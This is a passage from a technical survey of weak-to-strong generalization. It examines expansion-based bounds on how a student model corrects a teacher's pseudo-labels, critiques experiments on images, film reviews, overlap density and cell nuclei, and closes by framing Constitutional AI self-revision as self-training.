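true error ≤ (D − α)/(1 − 2α),

and Theorem 4.2 gives the same bound for unlabeled pages. With two classes the bound is exact, and rearranging it gives D = α + (1 − 2α)e, where e is the true error. This is the formula for labels that chance has flipped with probability α.

Wei and colleagues' additive version gives the same bound here as Lang and colleagues' theorem when q = (D − α)/(1 − 2α). For α = 0.10 and D = 0.11, both give 1.25%. This choice of q is allowed because data that expand for all sets also expand for all sets above a larger cutoff. Lang and colleagues argue that their theorem is more useful here than the additive version, which with q = 0 applies only to students that fit the pseudo-labels as well as possible. With the larger q, the additive version covers the other students too. The newer theorem's advantage is clearer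 where some mistakes have too few correct neighbors.

### Later extensions

Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, apply relative expansion to data with easy and hard patterns. The teacher can use only the easy patterns, while the student can learn both. Some examples contain both kinds, and the teacher labels these overlap examples well. It labels hard-only examples badly, with an error of ε. If correctly labeled overlap examples expand to wrongly labeled hard-only ones, the student's error on hard-only examples of a class is at most

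D_hard + ε − 2cε(1 − D_overlap − R_overlap).

D_hard is the student's disagreement with the teacher on hard-only examples. The other two terms are the student's disagreement and inconsistency on correctly labeled overlap examples. If ε = 0.4, c = 0.8, D_hard = 0.4 and the other two terms are 0.05 each, the bound is 0.224, a little over half the teacher's error.

To test the idea, Shin and colleagues used a language model with 0.5 billion parameters to label 19 datasets for a student with 8 billion. They varied the proportion of overlap examples in the student's training data. The student's accuracy generally rose with that proportion, and with too few overlap examples the student could end up worse than its teacher. They identified these examples automatically, using the teacher's confidence and the similarity between representations, so the experiment supports the general idea but does not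 measure c.

Other recent papers mostly apply the existing theorems to new tasks. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training* (2025) evaluates the bound from Theorem 4.1 for a network that outlines cell nuclei in images of brain tissue. The bound was 0.32, and the actual error was 0.17. By itself, this bound could establish an improvement over the teacher only if the teacher's error were above 0.32.

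*COSMOS* (2026) adopts Wei and colleagues' conditions for federated learning, in which separate devices train a shared model without pooling their data. In *COSMOS*, the devices exchange only pseudo-labels. *DC-W2S* (2026) studies models that score individual reasoning steps in biology. It proves that requiring a model to be stable across each step's neighborhood does not increase the complexity term in its generalization bound. This helps in generalizing from a training set to the population but does not weaken the expansion condition.

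Several new theorems do not assume expansion. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) derives the student's gain from its expected misfit with the teacher, and shows in a ridge regression example that a large enough student improves on the teacher. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, study networks that train only their last layer, on top of random features. For certain targets, the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so reducing the teacher's error tenfold would reduce the student's about a hundredfold. This is a much stronger improvement than the expansion bounds guarantee, but it depends on a specific kind of network and data.

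In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) analyze gradient descent, which the expansion theorems leave out. The teacher is a linear convolutional network, and the student is a two-layer nonlinear one. When data are plentiful, the student corrects wrong labels early in training, but training too long can make it worse again.

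## Whether images meet the conditions

Expansion concerns every photograph that could occur, which is too many to list. In 2020, Wei and colleagues got around this by using BigGAN, a neural network that turns random numbers into realistic pictures. Because BigGAN can produce any picture in its distribution, they could search for a picture's neighbors without relying on a sample to contain them.

### A search through generated images

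The test used generated pictures, 128 pixels square, in ten broad classes such as dogs, trucks and fungi. A classifier trained on 1,000 pictures per class labeled 93.74% of fresh ones correctly, so its mistake set had probability 0.0626. The researchers then took 200 pictures from each class and looked for a misclassified near-copy of each. Starting from the random numbers that had produced a picture x, the search adjusted these numbers, z, over 2,000 steps to minimize

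‖x − G(z)‖² − 10 · loss(z).

Here G(z) is the new picture and loss(z) is the classifier's cross-entropy loss on it for the correct class. The first term keeps the new picture close to x, and the second pushes it toward pictures the classifier gets wrong.

For 20% of the pictures, the search found a misclassified picture within a distance of 19.765. If pictures this close count as neighbors, the neighborhood of the mistake set contains about 20% of pictures, which is 3.2 times the size of the mistake set itself. The pictures in each pair looked very similar. The nearest pictures in a training set of 100,000 were much farther away, which supports the idea that a population can contain neighbors that a sample lacks.

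The factor of 3.2 depends on the chosen distance, because a larger distance would have given a larger neighborhood. Wei and colleagues describe 19.765 as an average change of 0.024 per pixel, but this appears to be the squared distance divided by the number of pixels. The typical change to a color value is closer to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. They judged by eye whether such changes preserve the true label, and did not measure μ. With c = 3.2 and this teacher error, their theorem guarantees an improvement only if μ is below about 0.2%.

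A bigger limitation is that the test measured the neighborhood of only one set, while the theorem requires every small set within a class to expand. Suppose half of the mistakes had no neighbors outside their own group. The other half, which has total probability 0.031, could have a neighborhood of probability 0.169, and the total would still be 0.2. A student could then repeat all the isolated mistakes without being inconsistent. Additive expansion is less demanding because it concerns only groups of mistakes above some size, but one measurement cannot check all of those either.

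Wei and colleagues next used the classifier as the teacher for 100,000 new images. They enforced consistency with virtual adversarial training, which looks for the small change to an image that most alters the student's prediction and penalizes the difference. The student's accuracy was 95.69%, and its error rate was about 31% lower than the teacher's.

They also tested the student on the misclassified pictures that the search found. They left out those within a distance of 1 of the starting picture, since the teacher had probably misclassified the starting picture too. The student labeled 67.27% of the rest correctly, and corrected more of those close to their starting pictures. The student had not been trained on these pictures or the starting ones.

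The theory predicts this pattern, but the pattern has another possible explanation. The search selected pictures because one classifier mislabeled them, and a different classifier would probably label many of them correctly. Those closest to a correctly labeled picture are also likely to lie near the boundary between classes, where a slight shift of the boundary is enough to correct them. The test did not include a second student trained on the same pseudo-labels without the consistency term, which would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

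### Self-training on a different dataset

Wei and colleagues made that comparison in another experiment from the same paper, in which the teacher trained on labeled images from one dataset and the student on unlabeled images from another. They added the parts of their objective one at a time. The table gives accuracy on the second dataset for four of the six dataset pairs they tried.

| Teacher's data → student's data | Teacher | Pseudo-labels only | With consistency | All parts | All parts except pseudo-labels |
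|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → MNIST-M | 57.3% | 60.7% | 79.8% | 93.8% | 28.9% |
| MNIST → SVHN | 35.8% | 38.3% | 41.7% | 46.8% | 20.6% |
| SynSigns → GTSRB | 77.8% | 85.7% | 90.5% | 95.4% | 42.8% |
| STL-10 → CIFAR-10 | 58.7% | 62.0% | 62.3% | 67.0% | 67.6% |

MNIST contains handwritten digits, MNIST-M puts them on colored backgrounds, and SVHN contains photographed house numbers. SynSigns and GTSRB are synthetic and real traffic signs, and the last pair is small photographs of objects. "All parts" includes two additions to consistency training. The first also disturbs the hidden layers, so that stability on the training set carries over better to new images. The second drops some of the pseudo-labels that the student fits worst and trains it to make confident predictions of its own instead.

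On MNIST-M, pseudo-labels alone added 3.4 points, and consistency added another 19.1. On CIFAR-10, consistency added only 0.3 points. That gain is too small to mean anything, because most figures come from a single run and the researchers used labeled images from the new dataset to tune the training and decide when to stop. In five of the six dataset pairs, the student did worse than the teacher without pseudo-labels, even though it still trained on the first dataset's true labels.

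The theorem requires the teacher's error to be below one third in every class, but three of the six teachers had average errors of 64.2%, 42.7% and 41.3%. Their students still gained between 8 and 37 points. The later theorem by Cai and colleagues might cover these cases, since it only requires the correct label to be the teacher's most common prediction in each subpopulation, by some margin. Nobody measured those margins here, so the gains show that self-training can work when the original assumptions fail, but not which weaker assumptions hold.

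Cai and colleagues' own 2021 experiment with FixMatch comes closer to their assumptions, because the new images showed different kinds of each object. Accuracy rose by about 16 points on these images and fell from 91.9% to 90.9% on the original kinds. Every model in the comparison started from SwAV, a network trained without labels to group similar images and put altered copies of an image in the same group. Cai and colleagues expect expansion in this network's features, where two kinds of insect can be close together even if no small change to the pixels connects them. Using these features makes expansion more plausible, but much of the neighborhood structure then comes from the pretrained network.

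They also tried two datasets, Office-31 and Office-Home, in which the images differ mostly in style, such as drawings versus photographs. Adding FixMatch to a method that already made the features of the two styles similar raised average accuracy by only 0.7 points on Office-31 and 1.6 points on Office-Home.

### Estimating how classes connect

In *Connect, Not Collapse*, Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022) tried to measure connections between groups of images directly. They studied networks that first trained by contrastive learning on unlabeled images from two domains, such as sketches and photographs, and then learned to classify from labeled images in only one. Their theory predicts that the classifier will also work in the other domain if altered images overlap more between groups that differ only in class, or only in domain, than between groups that differ in both. For example, a cropped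 photograph of a clock should resemble clock sketches and butterfly photographs more than butterfly sketches.

To estimate the overlap between two groups, they trained a classifier to tell altered images from one group apart from altered images from the other. If the groups overlap completely, the classifier can only guess and has an error of 50%. If they don't overlap at all, a good enough classifier has an error near zero. They used Living-17, which contains photographs of several kinds of each animal, and DomainNet, which contains images in several visual styles.

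| Dataset and classifier | Groups differ in class | Groups differ in domain | Groups differ in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17, trained from scratch | 21.4% | 36.6% | 19.6% |
| DomainNet, trained from scratch | 32.9% | 27.4% | 25.1% |
| DomainNet, starting from CLIP | 1.4% | 4.6% | 0.5% |

Every row shows the predicted ordering, but the error rates depend heavily on the classifier. Starting from CLIP, a network already trained on a large collection of images, cut the error between domains from 27.4% to 4.6%, so most of the apparent overlap came from the difficulty of training a classifier on few examples. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates from classifiers trained from scratch may be too high.

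The estimates still helped predict transfer. For 12 pairs of DomainNet domains, a formula based on two ratios (overlap across domains and overlap across classes, each divided by overlap across both) accounted for 78% of the variation in how well SwAV transferred, though it has two fitted exponents, which is a lot for 12 points. The formula accounted for only 21% on average with methods that don't use contrastive learning, so it doesn't just measure how hard each pair is.

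Shen and colleagues found stronger evidence by changing the pretraining data. They pretrained networks only on the images whose domain was easiest to recognize, which removed the images most likely to connect the two domains. Accuracy in the new domain was 4 to 16 points lower than with random subsets of the same size. This suggests that connecting images matter for contrastive learning. It does not establish expansion, because two groups can overlap substantially on average even if a small set within one of them has no neighbors outside itself.

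### When altered images never coincide

The main objection is that altered copies of different images may hardly overlap. Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, tested this on CIFAR-10. For each class, they trained a network to identify which of 5,000 originals an altered image came from. They used the alterations from a popular contrastive method, including random crops, color changes and blurring. The network was right more than 99.5% of the time on new alterations, compared with 0.02% for guessing.

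If every altered image can be traced to a single original, no two originals share a variation. Each image's only neighbor is then itself, and the expansion factor is 1. A student can copy every pseudo-label and apply it to all variations of the image with perfect consistency, so Wei and colleagues' theorem does not apply.

Saunshi and colleagues prove a similar result for contrastive learning. They start with a network that represents the classes well and shuffle its outputs among the images, so that all copies of one image get the representation that copies of another had. Copies of the same image still match and different images are still apart, so the contrastive loss does not change. But the shuffle can mix the classes, and if the representation has few dimensions compared with the number of images, some shuffle leaves every linear classifier close to chance. A guarantee that depends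 only on the data, the alterations, the number of dimensions and the loss must also hold for the shuffled network, so it cannot ensure accuracy much above chance.

The 99.5% figure challenges Wei and colleagues less directly than it challenges theories based on overlap within the training set. Wei and colleagues never expected neighbors among a few thousand images, and an image outside the sample could still connect two inside it. They also count two images as neighbors if they share even one variation, however rarely it occurs. The figure is also a problem for average-case consistency, where a connection that rarely occurs has little effect.

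Zhang and colleagues used a pretrained network to link images in their 2025 cropping experiment. They argue that strong crops connect images of a class, since the tires of different cars look alike. But the alterations behind the 99.5% result included strong crops. Two tires can look alike to a person or a pretrained network and still differ in enough pixels for another network to identify which photograph each came from.

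### The hypercube example

Saunshi and colleagues use a small example to show that learning can succeed without any overlap. Each input is a list of D numbers, all +1 or −1, and the label depends only on the first k. An alteration multiplies all the remaining numbers by the same random factor between 0 and 1. With k = 1, for instance, (+1, +1, −1) might become (+1, +0.4, −0.4). The signs of an altered list always reveal the original, so no two inputs have a variation in common, even though the alteration looks helpful because it changes only the irrelevant numbers.

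Representations in this example can have the same contrastive loss and very different accuracy.

| Representation | Contrastive loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal, constructed by hand | 4.939 | 100% |
| Spurious, constructed by hand | 4.939 | 50% |
| Trained neural network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| The same network with a penalty on large weights | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Trained linear function | 5.134 | 99.5% |

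The linear function has the worst loss of the five and nearly the best accuracy. Shrinking the irrelevant numbers changes a weighted sum unless their weights are zero, so a linear function must ignore them to be consistent. A more flexible network can still use their signs, which shrinking does not change.

The example carries over to self-training. Suppose the eight inputs are lists of three numbers, the true label is the sign of the first number, and the teacher mislabels one input. An unrestricted student can copy all eight pseudo-labels and be perfectly consistent. If the student can only output the sign of a weighted sum, however, the first number decides the sign as the last two shrink toward zero, unless its weight is zero. A consistent student must therefore either follow the first number or ignore it.

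A student that follows the first number contradicts one pseudo-label, while a student that ignores it contradicts at least three. The student that ignores it gives the same label to any two inputs that differ only in the first number, but the teacher gives different labels to three of the four such pairs. The consistent student that best fits the pseudo-labels therefore corrects the teacher's mistake, even though no input has a neighbor other than itself.

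Saunshi and colleagues produced a similar effect with photographs by adding to each CIFAR-10 image a few pixels that identified it even after it was altered. A vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer reached a low contrastive loss but classified the images barely better than chance. A ResNet, which is a convolutional network, had a much higher loss but still classified them well.

### Counting only the patterns a network can produce

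HaoChen and Ma (2022), in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, replied by requiring expansion only against patterns that the network can produce, much as Lang and colleagues later did for pseudo-labels. For a group S of altered images and a function g that the network can compute, they define

Q(g) = average of (g(x) − g(x′))² over copies of the same image / average of (g(x) − g(x′))² over random pairs in S.

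A value of Q(g) near zero means that g splits the group without separating copies of the same image. Their condition is that, for some β > 0, Q(g) ≥ β for every g the network can compute.

In the hypercube example with k = 1, the sign of the second number splits the group of inputs that begin with +1 in half. It never separates two copies of an input, so it has Q = 0. Any linear function that varies within the group has Q = 1/4. An unrestricted network can therefore divide the group into single inputs without separating copies of the same input, but a linear network can't divide the group at all without separating some copies.

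Suppose the data divide into m equally common groups, each with a single label, and two copies of an image fall in different groups with probability p. If the network can also represent the groups exactly, HaoChen and Ma prove that a linear classifier on the best m-dimensional representation has a squared error of at most

p / (β(1 − mp)).

With ten groups, p = 0.01 and β = 0.25, the bound is 0.044. It does not require any two images to share a variation. Another example suggests how this could apply to photographs. A network whose output can change only gradually cannot separate clusters that lie close together, even when no alteration connects them.

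The reply shows that a guarantee is possible without overlap. It is much less clear whether real networks satisfy the new condition. HaoChen and Ma trained four networks on CIFAR-10 and estimated how cleanly each could divide the images into m groups. Lower numbers in the table mean that fewer copies of the same image end up in different groups.

| Number of groups | Vision transformer | Wide ResNet | ResNet-101 | ResNet-18 |
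|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.072 | 0.080 | 0.053 | 0.131 |
| 30 | 0.108 | 0.093 | 0.090 | 0.166 |
| 100 | 0.168 | 0.138 | 0.163 | 0.224 |
| 300 | 0.389 | 0.340 | 0.459 | 0.521 |

They conclude that the networks can produce a good division into ten groups but not into 300. However, the theory requires that no network can split any of the ten groups cleanly, and they call their test a "crude surrogate" for this. The Wide ResNet divides the images into 30 groups almost as cleanly as into ten, so it may well be able to split some classes. The values would also increase somewhat from top to bottom with any network, because the measure averages over the cleanest divisions first. And a high value for 300 groups could mean that training failed to find a good division even though the network can produce one.

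The reply also leaves out the training method. In the hypercube experiment, the same network went from 74.1% to 89.5% when Saunshi and colleagues added a penalty on large weights. A condition based only on which functions a network can compute does not explain this difference unless the restriction includes the penalty.

### A recent measurement on cell nuclei

In December 2025, Bai and colleagues presented a network that outlines cell nuclei in brain tissue, and they estimated relative expansion for real images with real pseudo-labels. The teacher was the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose network for outlining objects, whose output they filtered with simple rules. They cut out image patches around nuclei, marked each outline correct or incorrect by comparing it with manual annotations, and defined neighbors by similarity of features.

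They estimated c at 0.43. The teacher's error was 0.19 and the student's was 0.16. The paper's text gives the student's error as 0.17, but its table lists that figure as the student's disagreement with the pseudo-labels. Lang and colleagues' bound was 0.32, well above the teacher's error. With the same disagreement and inconsistency, the bound would have been below the teacher's error only if c had exceeded about 0.92.

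The student outperformed its teacher, but the measured expansion is too weak for this theorem to explain the improvement. The student also had the advantage of receiving eight image channels instead of the teacher's two, and of training on artificial overlaps between nuclei, which the researchers created to teach it a skill the teacher lacked.

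## Measuring expansion in text with paraphrases

The expansion estimate for cell nuclei in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training* follows a method that Lang and colleagues developed in 2024 for film reviews. Text suits this method because a language model can paraphrase a review, changing many of its words while keeping its meaning.

### Estimating c from a sample

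Take the reviews of one class, and let G be those with a correct pseudo-label and M those with a wrong one. Let U be the part of G that some student labels correctly and consistently. U expands to M by the ratio

(share of M with a neighbor in U) / (share of G that lies in U).

The expansion factor c is the smallest such ratio over all sets U that the available students can produce and that make up more than a share q of G.

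The numerator is harder to measure than the denominator, which only requires counting, because a sample of a few hundred reviews probably contains no two that paraphrase each other, even if every review has many possible paraphrases. Lang and colleagues therefore use a neighbor generator, which takes each review in M and produces one neighbor that belongs in G. If the student labels this neighbor correctly and consistently, the original review has a neighbor in U. The generator can miss other neighbors, so for any given U the estimated ratio tends to be too low.

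If we ignore consistency, the estimate compares two accuracies. For example, if a student is right on 90% of G and on 72% of the neighbors generated from M, the ratio is 0.8.

Finding the smallest ratio is a separate problem. Checking exactly whether every subset expands is coNP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently for large samples. A single bad subset disproves expansion, but 100 examples have about 10³⁰ subsets. Lang and colleagues' theorems require expansion only for the subsets that students can produce, and Lang and colleagues leave open whether those can be searched efficiently. In practice, they retrain the student on random parts of the training data, calculate the ratio for each student and keep the lowest. The true minimum may be lower, since they might have missed a student with a smaller ratio.

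They also prove that a large enough sample gives a reliable answer. With high probability, no set's ratio in the sample exceeds its ratio in the population by more than an amount on the order of

√(V/n),

up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of sampled examples from M. V is the VC dimension of the collection of sets, a standard measure of its complexity: the largest number of examples that the sets can divide in every possible way. For two-class students, the VC dimension of their mistake sets is no larger than that of the students themselves. This is why restricting attention to sets that students produce matters. The collection of all subsets has no useful limit on V.

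The guarantee is far too weak to apply to the experiment. A linear classifier on embeddings of 768 numbers, the size used here, has V = 769. The theorem would then require more than 800 million mislabeled reviews to guarantee an error below 0.1, using its full constants, equal samples from G and M, and sets that cover at least three quarters of G. The test data contain roughly 110 mislabeled negative reviews and 165 mislabeled positive ones. Bounds of this kind are usually very pessimistic, so the estimates may be much better than the theorem guarantees, but the theorem establishes only that checking expansion is possible in principle.

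### The film-review experiment

The data were IMDb film reviews, 25,000 for training and 25,000 for testing, half of them positive. The teacher was the two-word rule, which labeled about 6% of the reviews. If a review contained both "incredible" and "horrible", the word that appeared more often determined the label, and a tie left the review unlabeled.

The student was a linear classifier on SentenceBERT embeddings. Lang and colleagues trained it five times, each time on a random 80% of the pseudo-labeled reviews. They decided when to stop training by checking the classifier against the pseudo-labels, not the true labels, of the other 20%. They did not tune the training settings.

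The neighbor generator worked in two steps. Suppose a negative review complains that watching the film was "an incredible burden", which the rule labels positive. A paraphrase model first rewrites the review with both of the rule's words blocked, changing the phrase to "a burden". GPT-4 then paraphrases a sentence of the new version to include the word that matches the true label, producing "a horrible burden", which the rule labels correctly. At each step, a classifier trained on true labels rejected paraphrases whose sentiment seemed to have changed.

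The table gives the results for reviews that the rule labeled. The student's figures are for the worst of the five runs.

| | Negative reviews (label 0) | Positive reviews (label 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Measured c | 0.848 | 0.497 |
| Teacher error, α | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Student's disagreement with pseudo-labels, D | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Error bound | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Student's true error | 0.04 | 0.35 |

The student corrected the teacher on negative reviews but not on positive ones, and the bounds fall on the matching sides of the teacher's error. These bounds come from the sharper version of Theorem 4.1, with the student's inconsistency R set to zero. The simple version, D + α(1 − 3c/2), gives

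0.12 + 0.11(1 − 1.272) = 0.090 for negative reviews,

0.29 + 0.33(1 − 0.746) = 0.374 for positive reviews.

It reaches the same verdicts, but with much less room to spare on negative reviews.

The difference between the classes comes mainly from c rather than the teacher's error. For the sharper bound to fall below the teacher's error, c would have to exceed similar thresholds in the two classes, about 0.58 on negative reviews and 0.56 on positive ones. The measured c is far above the threshold on negative reviews and somewhat below it on positive ones. If positive reviews had the c of negative ones, with everything else unchanged, their bound would be 7.5% instead of 37%. The shortfall on positive reviews is small, though, and with about 165 mislabeled reviews, chance alone could move the estimate of c by around 0.05.

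We can also calculate from these figures how many labels the student corrected and how many it newly got wrong. With two classes, D is the sum of these two shares, and the student's true error is α, minus the share it corrected, plus the share it newly got wrong. If the worst figures for each class come from the same run, the student corrected 9.5% of the labeled negative reviews and newly got 2.5% wrong. On positive reviews, it corrected 13.5% and newly got 15.5% wrong. It therefore corrected about 41% of the rule's mistakes on positive reviews but made slightly more new mistakes than it corrected.

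The theory predicts that a consistent student will correct a share of the mistakes that is at least c times the share of G it gets right. This minimum is about 82% on negative reviews and 38% on positive ones. The actual shares were slightly higher, at about 86% and 41%.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the estimate of c depends on how often the student correctly labels paraphrases of examples the teacher got wrong. A student that does so will probably label many of the original examples correctly too, whether or not expansion is the cause. The estimate is therefore partly a measure of the result it is supposed to explain. Estimating c before training, or on students other than the ones under study, would be a stronger test.

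The contrast between the two classes is also less sharp on average than in the worst runs. Over the five runs, the student averaged 69.1% accuracy on the labeled positive reviews, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points, slightly above the rule's 67.1%. On negative reviews it averaged 95.5%, against 89.5% for the rule. Its average error there was therefore 4.5%, so the 0.04 in the table cannot be the worst of the same five runs. Given the reported spread of 1.4 points, at least one run must have had an error slightly above 5%, close to the bound.

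Lang and colleagues also measured expansion in the opposite direction, from wrongly labeled reviews to correctly labeled ones, which the additive condition of Wei and colleagues requires. It was 0.17 on negative reviews, above the necessary 0.12, but 0.32 on positive reviews, below the necessary 0.49. Lang and colleagues count this in favor of their own theorem, which still applies to positive reviews. But its bound there exceeds the teacher's error, so neither theorem guarantees an improvement.

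### Reviews with neither word

Most of the student's success was on reviews that the rule never labeled. It averaged 81.8% accuracy on all test reviews, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of student trained on true labels. A bag-of-words student trained on the same pseudo-labels reproduced the rule's label wherever the rule applied and called every other review negative, for an overall accuracy of 50.1%.

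Theorem 4.2 bounds the error on unlabeled reviews if they expand both to correctly labeled and to wrongly labeled reviews. Lang and colleagues estimated the two factors separately and used a version of the theorem that allows them to differ:

error ≤ (D − c₂α) / (c₁ − (c₁ + c₂)α).

Here c₁ is the expansion to correctly labeled reviews and c₂ the expansion to wrongly labeled ones. The formula again leaves out inconsistency and assumes a small cutoff q. Using only c₁ gives the looser bound D/(c₁(1 − α)).

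| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| c₁, to correct pseudo-labels | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| c₂, to wrong pseudo-labels | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Bound using only c₁ | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Bound using both | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Student's error, worst run | 0.16 | 0.29 |

Guessing at random would give an error of 0.5, so only the bound that uses both factors is informative. For negative reviews, that bound is sensitive to small changes in its inputs because its numerator and denominator are both close to zero. Lowering D from 0.12 to 0.115 would reduce the bound to about 0.21, and raising D to 0.125 would increase it to about 0.50.

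To measure c₁ for negative reviews, the researchers had the generator remove "horrible" from correctly labeled reviews, then compared how often the student erred on the results and on ordinary unlabeled reviews. The value is plausibly low because a review that contained "horrible" is probably still harsh without the word, and so easy to classify. The student's mistakes are more likely to be on mild or mixed reviews, which closely resemble few of the labeled ones.

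### Problems with paraphrases made to order

The generator may raise the measured expansion between G and M. To keep the true label fixed, it discards paraphrases that a classifier trained on true labels gets wrong. If that classifier was the linear one on SentenceBERT embeddings, as the paper's description suggests, the filter removes paraphrases that the student would probably get wrong too. The student then looks more accurate on the remaining paraphrases, which raises c. The filter is also imperfect, because a classifier of this kind misclassifies 10.6% of ordinary reviews.

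A bigger gap is that the bounds assume perfect consistency, and Lang and colleagues did not report how consistent their students were. For negative reviews, the sharper bound stays below the teacher's error as long as no more than about 26% of the labeled reviews have a paraphrase that the student labels differently. The simple bound allows only about 7%. For positive reviews, the simple bound's premise leaves almost no room for inconsistency. A classifier not trained to be stable could easily exceed these limits, because one paraphrase labeled differently is enough for a review to count as inconsistent.

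Average-case consistency is a more realistic standard, but it requires robust expansion, meaning that a neighborhood stays large after losing some of its links. The generator produces one paraphrase per review, chosen to cross from a wrong pseudo-label to a correct one. This can show that a link exists, but not how much of the review's total link weight it carries. If nearly all the natural paraphrases of "an incredible burden" keep the word "incredible" or drop it without adding "horrible", the links to correctly pseudo-labeled paraphrases could be among the first lost.

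The experiment also covers just one dataset and one crude teacher, whose mistakes depend on a single word. Replacing that word turns a mistake into a correctly labeled neighbor. But when a language model supplies the pseudo-labels, nobody knows in advance which change to a text would make the model label it correctly.

### Texts with easy and hard patterns

Overlap density is simpler to measure. It is the share of examples that contain both an easy pattern and a hard one, and Shin and colleagues linked it to relative expansion. In film reviews, the easy pattern might be a blunt word such as "boring" and the hard pattern might be irony. A review that calls a film boring and then thanks the director for "only" four hours of it contains both. The student can learn from the teacher's correct label that this kind of irony is negative, and then classify ironic reviews that contain no blunt words.

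Nobody labels texts this way, so Shin and colleagues detect the overlap examples in two steps:

1. They sort the examples by the teacher's confidence and use a change-point method, which looks for a shift in a sequence of numbers, to choose a threshold. Examples below it count as hard-only.
2. They compare each remaining example with all the hard-only ones, using a network's last-layer activations, and keep its highest similarity. A second change point separates the overlap examples, which resemble some hard-only example, from the easy-only ones.

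In the experiments with language models, the teacher was Qwen1.5 and the student was a linear classifier on the representations of Llama 3. For most of the 19 datasets, the teacher trained on 5,000 examples and labeled another 5,000. The detected overlap averaged 77% for Amazon product reviews, 63% for short film-review excerpts and 13% for PAWS, a set of sentence pairs that share most of their words but may differ in meaning.

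The student's accuracy generally rose with the share of overlap examples in a training set of fixed size. However, the teacher is confident on overlap examples by construction, so their pseudo-labels are probably more accurate, which could also explain the rise. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings, the detector classified 2,957 examples as hard-only and 499 as easy-only. Increasing the overlap there mostly replaced low-confidence examples, so more accurate labels alone might account for the gain.

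A simulation with artificial data separates these explanations better. The teacher had no access to the hard features, and the researchers added one type of example at a time. Adding overlap examples raised the student's accuracy mainly on hard-only examples. Adding easy-only examples, which also had reliable labels, did not improve accuracy on hard-only examples, and neither did adding more hard-only examples, whose labels were noisy. This supports the mechanism, but the researchers built the data to contain it.

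The detector's reliability on real text is less clear. In separate experiments with handwritten rules as teachers, it found an average of 4,485 overlap examples among 10,000 IMDb reviews, but the standard deviation over repeated runs was 2,621. In the simulation, the student's accuracy dropped markedly once 30% or more of the supposed overlap examples were actually easy-only.

Shin and colleagues also used the detector to choose where to collect more data. Their algorithm samples from several sources, drawing more and more from the one with the most detected overlap while still sampling the others occasionally. With one source at 90% overlap and another at 10%, it produced better students than random sampling on Amazon reviews and on DREAM, a set of questions about dialogues. The researchers do not expect this on every dataset. Because they used the same detector to create the two sources,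 the test does not independently check that the detector finds the right examples.

High overlap density does not guarantee expansion. Overlap density measures how many examples resemble at least one hard-only example, whereas relative expansion depends on how many hard-only examples have such a neighbor. A thousand overlap examples might all resemble the same few hard-only ones, leaving the rest without any correctly labeled neighbor.

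### Distance from correct pseudo-labels

*Disentangling Latent Shifts of In-Context Learning with Weak Supervision* (Jukić and Šnajder, 2024) examined where corrections occur, using the same language model as teacher and student. The teacher's prompt contained 16 labeled examples before each question. The student's prompt contained only the question, and the student learned to match the teacher's output by training a small set of added weights on 100 unlabeled examples. With Llama 3, accuracy rose from 75.1% to 86.0% on RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, and from 93.5% to 96.1% on film-review sentiment.

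In these runs, the researchers shuffled the 16 examples before every pass through the data. The order affects the teacher's answers, so the student might improve just by averaging over orders. But the student still reached 83.4% on RTE with a fixed order, so this averaging explains at most a small part of its gain on that task.

Jukić and Šnajder then pooled their language-understanding tasks and sorted test examples into ten groups by their distance from the nearest training example with a correct pseudo-label, measured in the model's internal representations. The student corrected more mistakes in the closer groups. The correlation between distance and the correction rate was −0.968, and −0.916 when the test examples came from a different dataset. The student also turned right answers into wrong ones more often when they were far from correct pseudo-labels. Its outputs were less sensitive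 to small changes in the input than the teacher's, which is indirect evidence of greater consistency.

Expansion predicts this pattern, which here comes from a language model's own pseudo-labels instead of a two-word rule. But Jukić and Šnajder did not estimate c, and examples near correctly labeled ones may simply be more typical and easier to classify. Comparing these distances with the distance to the nearest wrongly labeled example would help distinguish the two explanations.

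## Whether a model's own revisions meet the conditions

Self-revision resembles self-training because a model, rather than a person, produces the training target. But the target is a whole text instead of a label, so applying the theory requires first defining what counts as an example, a label and a neighbor.

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced the procedure in *Constitutional AI* to make an assistant less harmful. It uses a short list of written principles, called the constitution, instead of human labels for harm.

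1. The researchers give a helpful model a prompt that invites a harmful answer, such as a request for help with hacking into a neighbor's wifi. The model writes a draft.
2. A prepared instruction tells the model to criticize the draft, for example by pointing out anything dangerous or illegal in it.
3. Another instruction tells the model to rewrite the draft without those faults.
4. The researchers drop the draft and the critique, and pair the original prompt with the rewritten response.
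5. A model trains to produce the rewritten response from the prompt alone.

Bai and colleagues collected four successive revisions for each of 182,831 prompts, about 731,000 in total, and drew one of 16 principles at random for each revision. They added about 271,000 ordinary helpful responses and fine-tuned a pretrained model on the mixture. The second stage of their method uses reinforcement learning.

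Recent work keeps the same basic steps. *Reflect* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1-Mini on 1,664 responses that a model had revised under a constitution. In *Beyond Preferences* (2026), the critique lists the required changes and the rewrite may make only those. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) reports a similar approach in Apertus, a Swiss language model whose principles come from Swiss constitutional values.

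### Better than the drafts or better than the revisions

The teacher here is the whole process of drafting, criticizing and rewriting, and the pseudo-label is the revision. Suppose 30% of the drafts and 20% of the revisions are bad. A student that gives bad answers 22% of the time is better than the old model but slightly worse than its training data. It has learned to make in one step most of the improvement that used to take three. Imitating the revisions is enough to achieve this, without help from neighboring examples. The student would show pseudo-label correction only if its error rate were below 20%.

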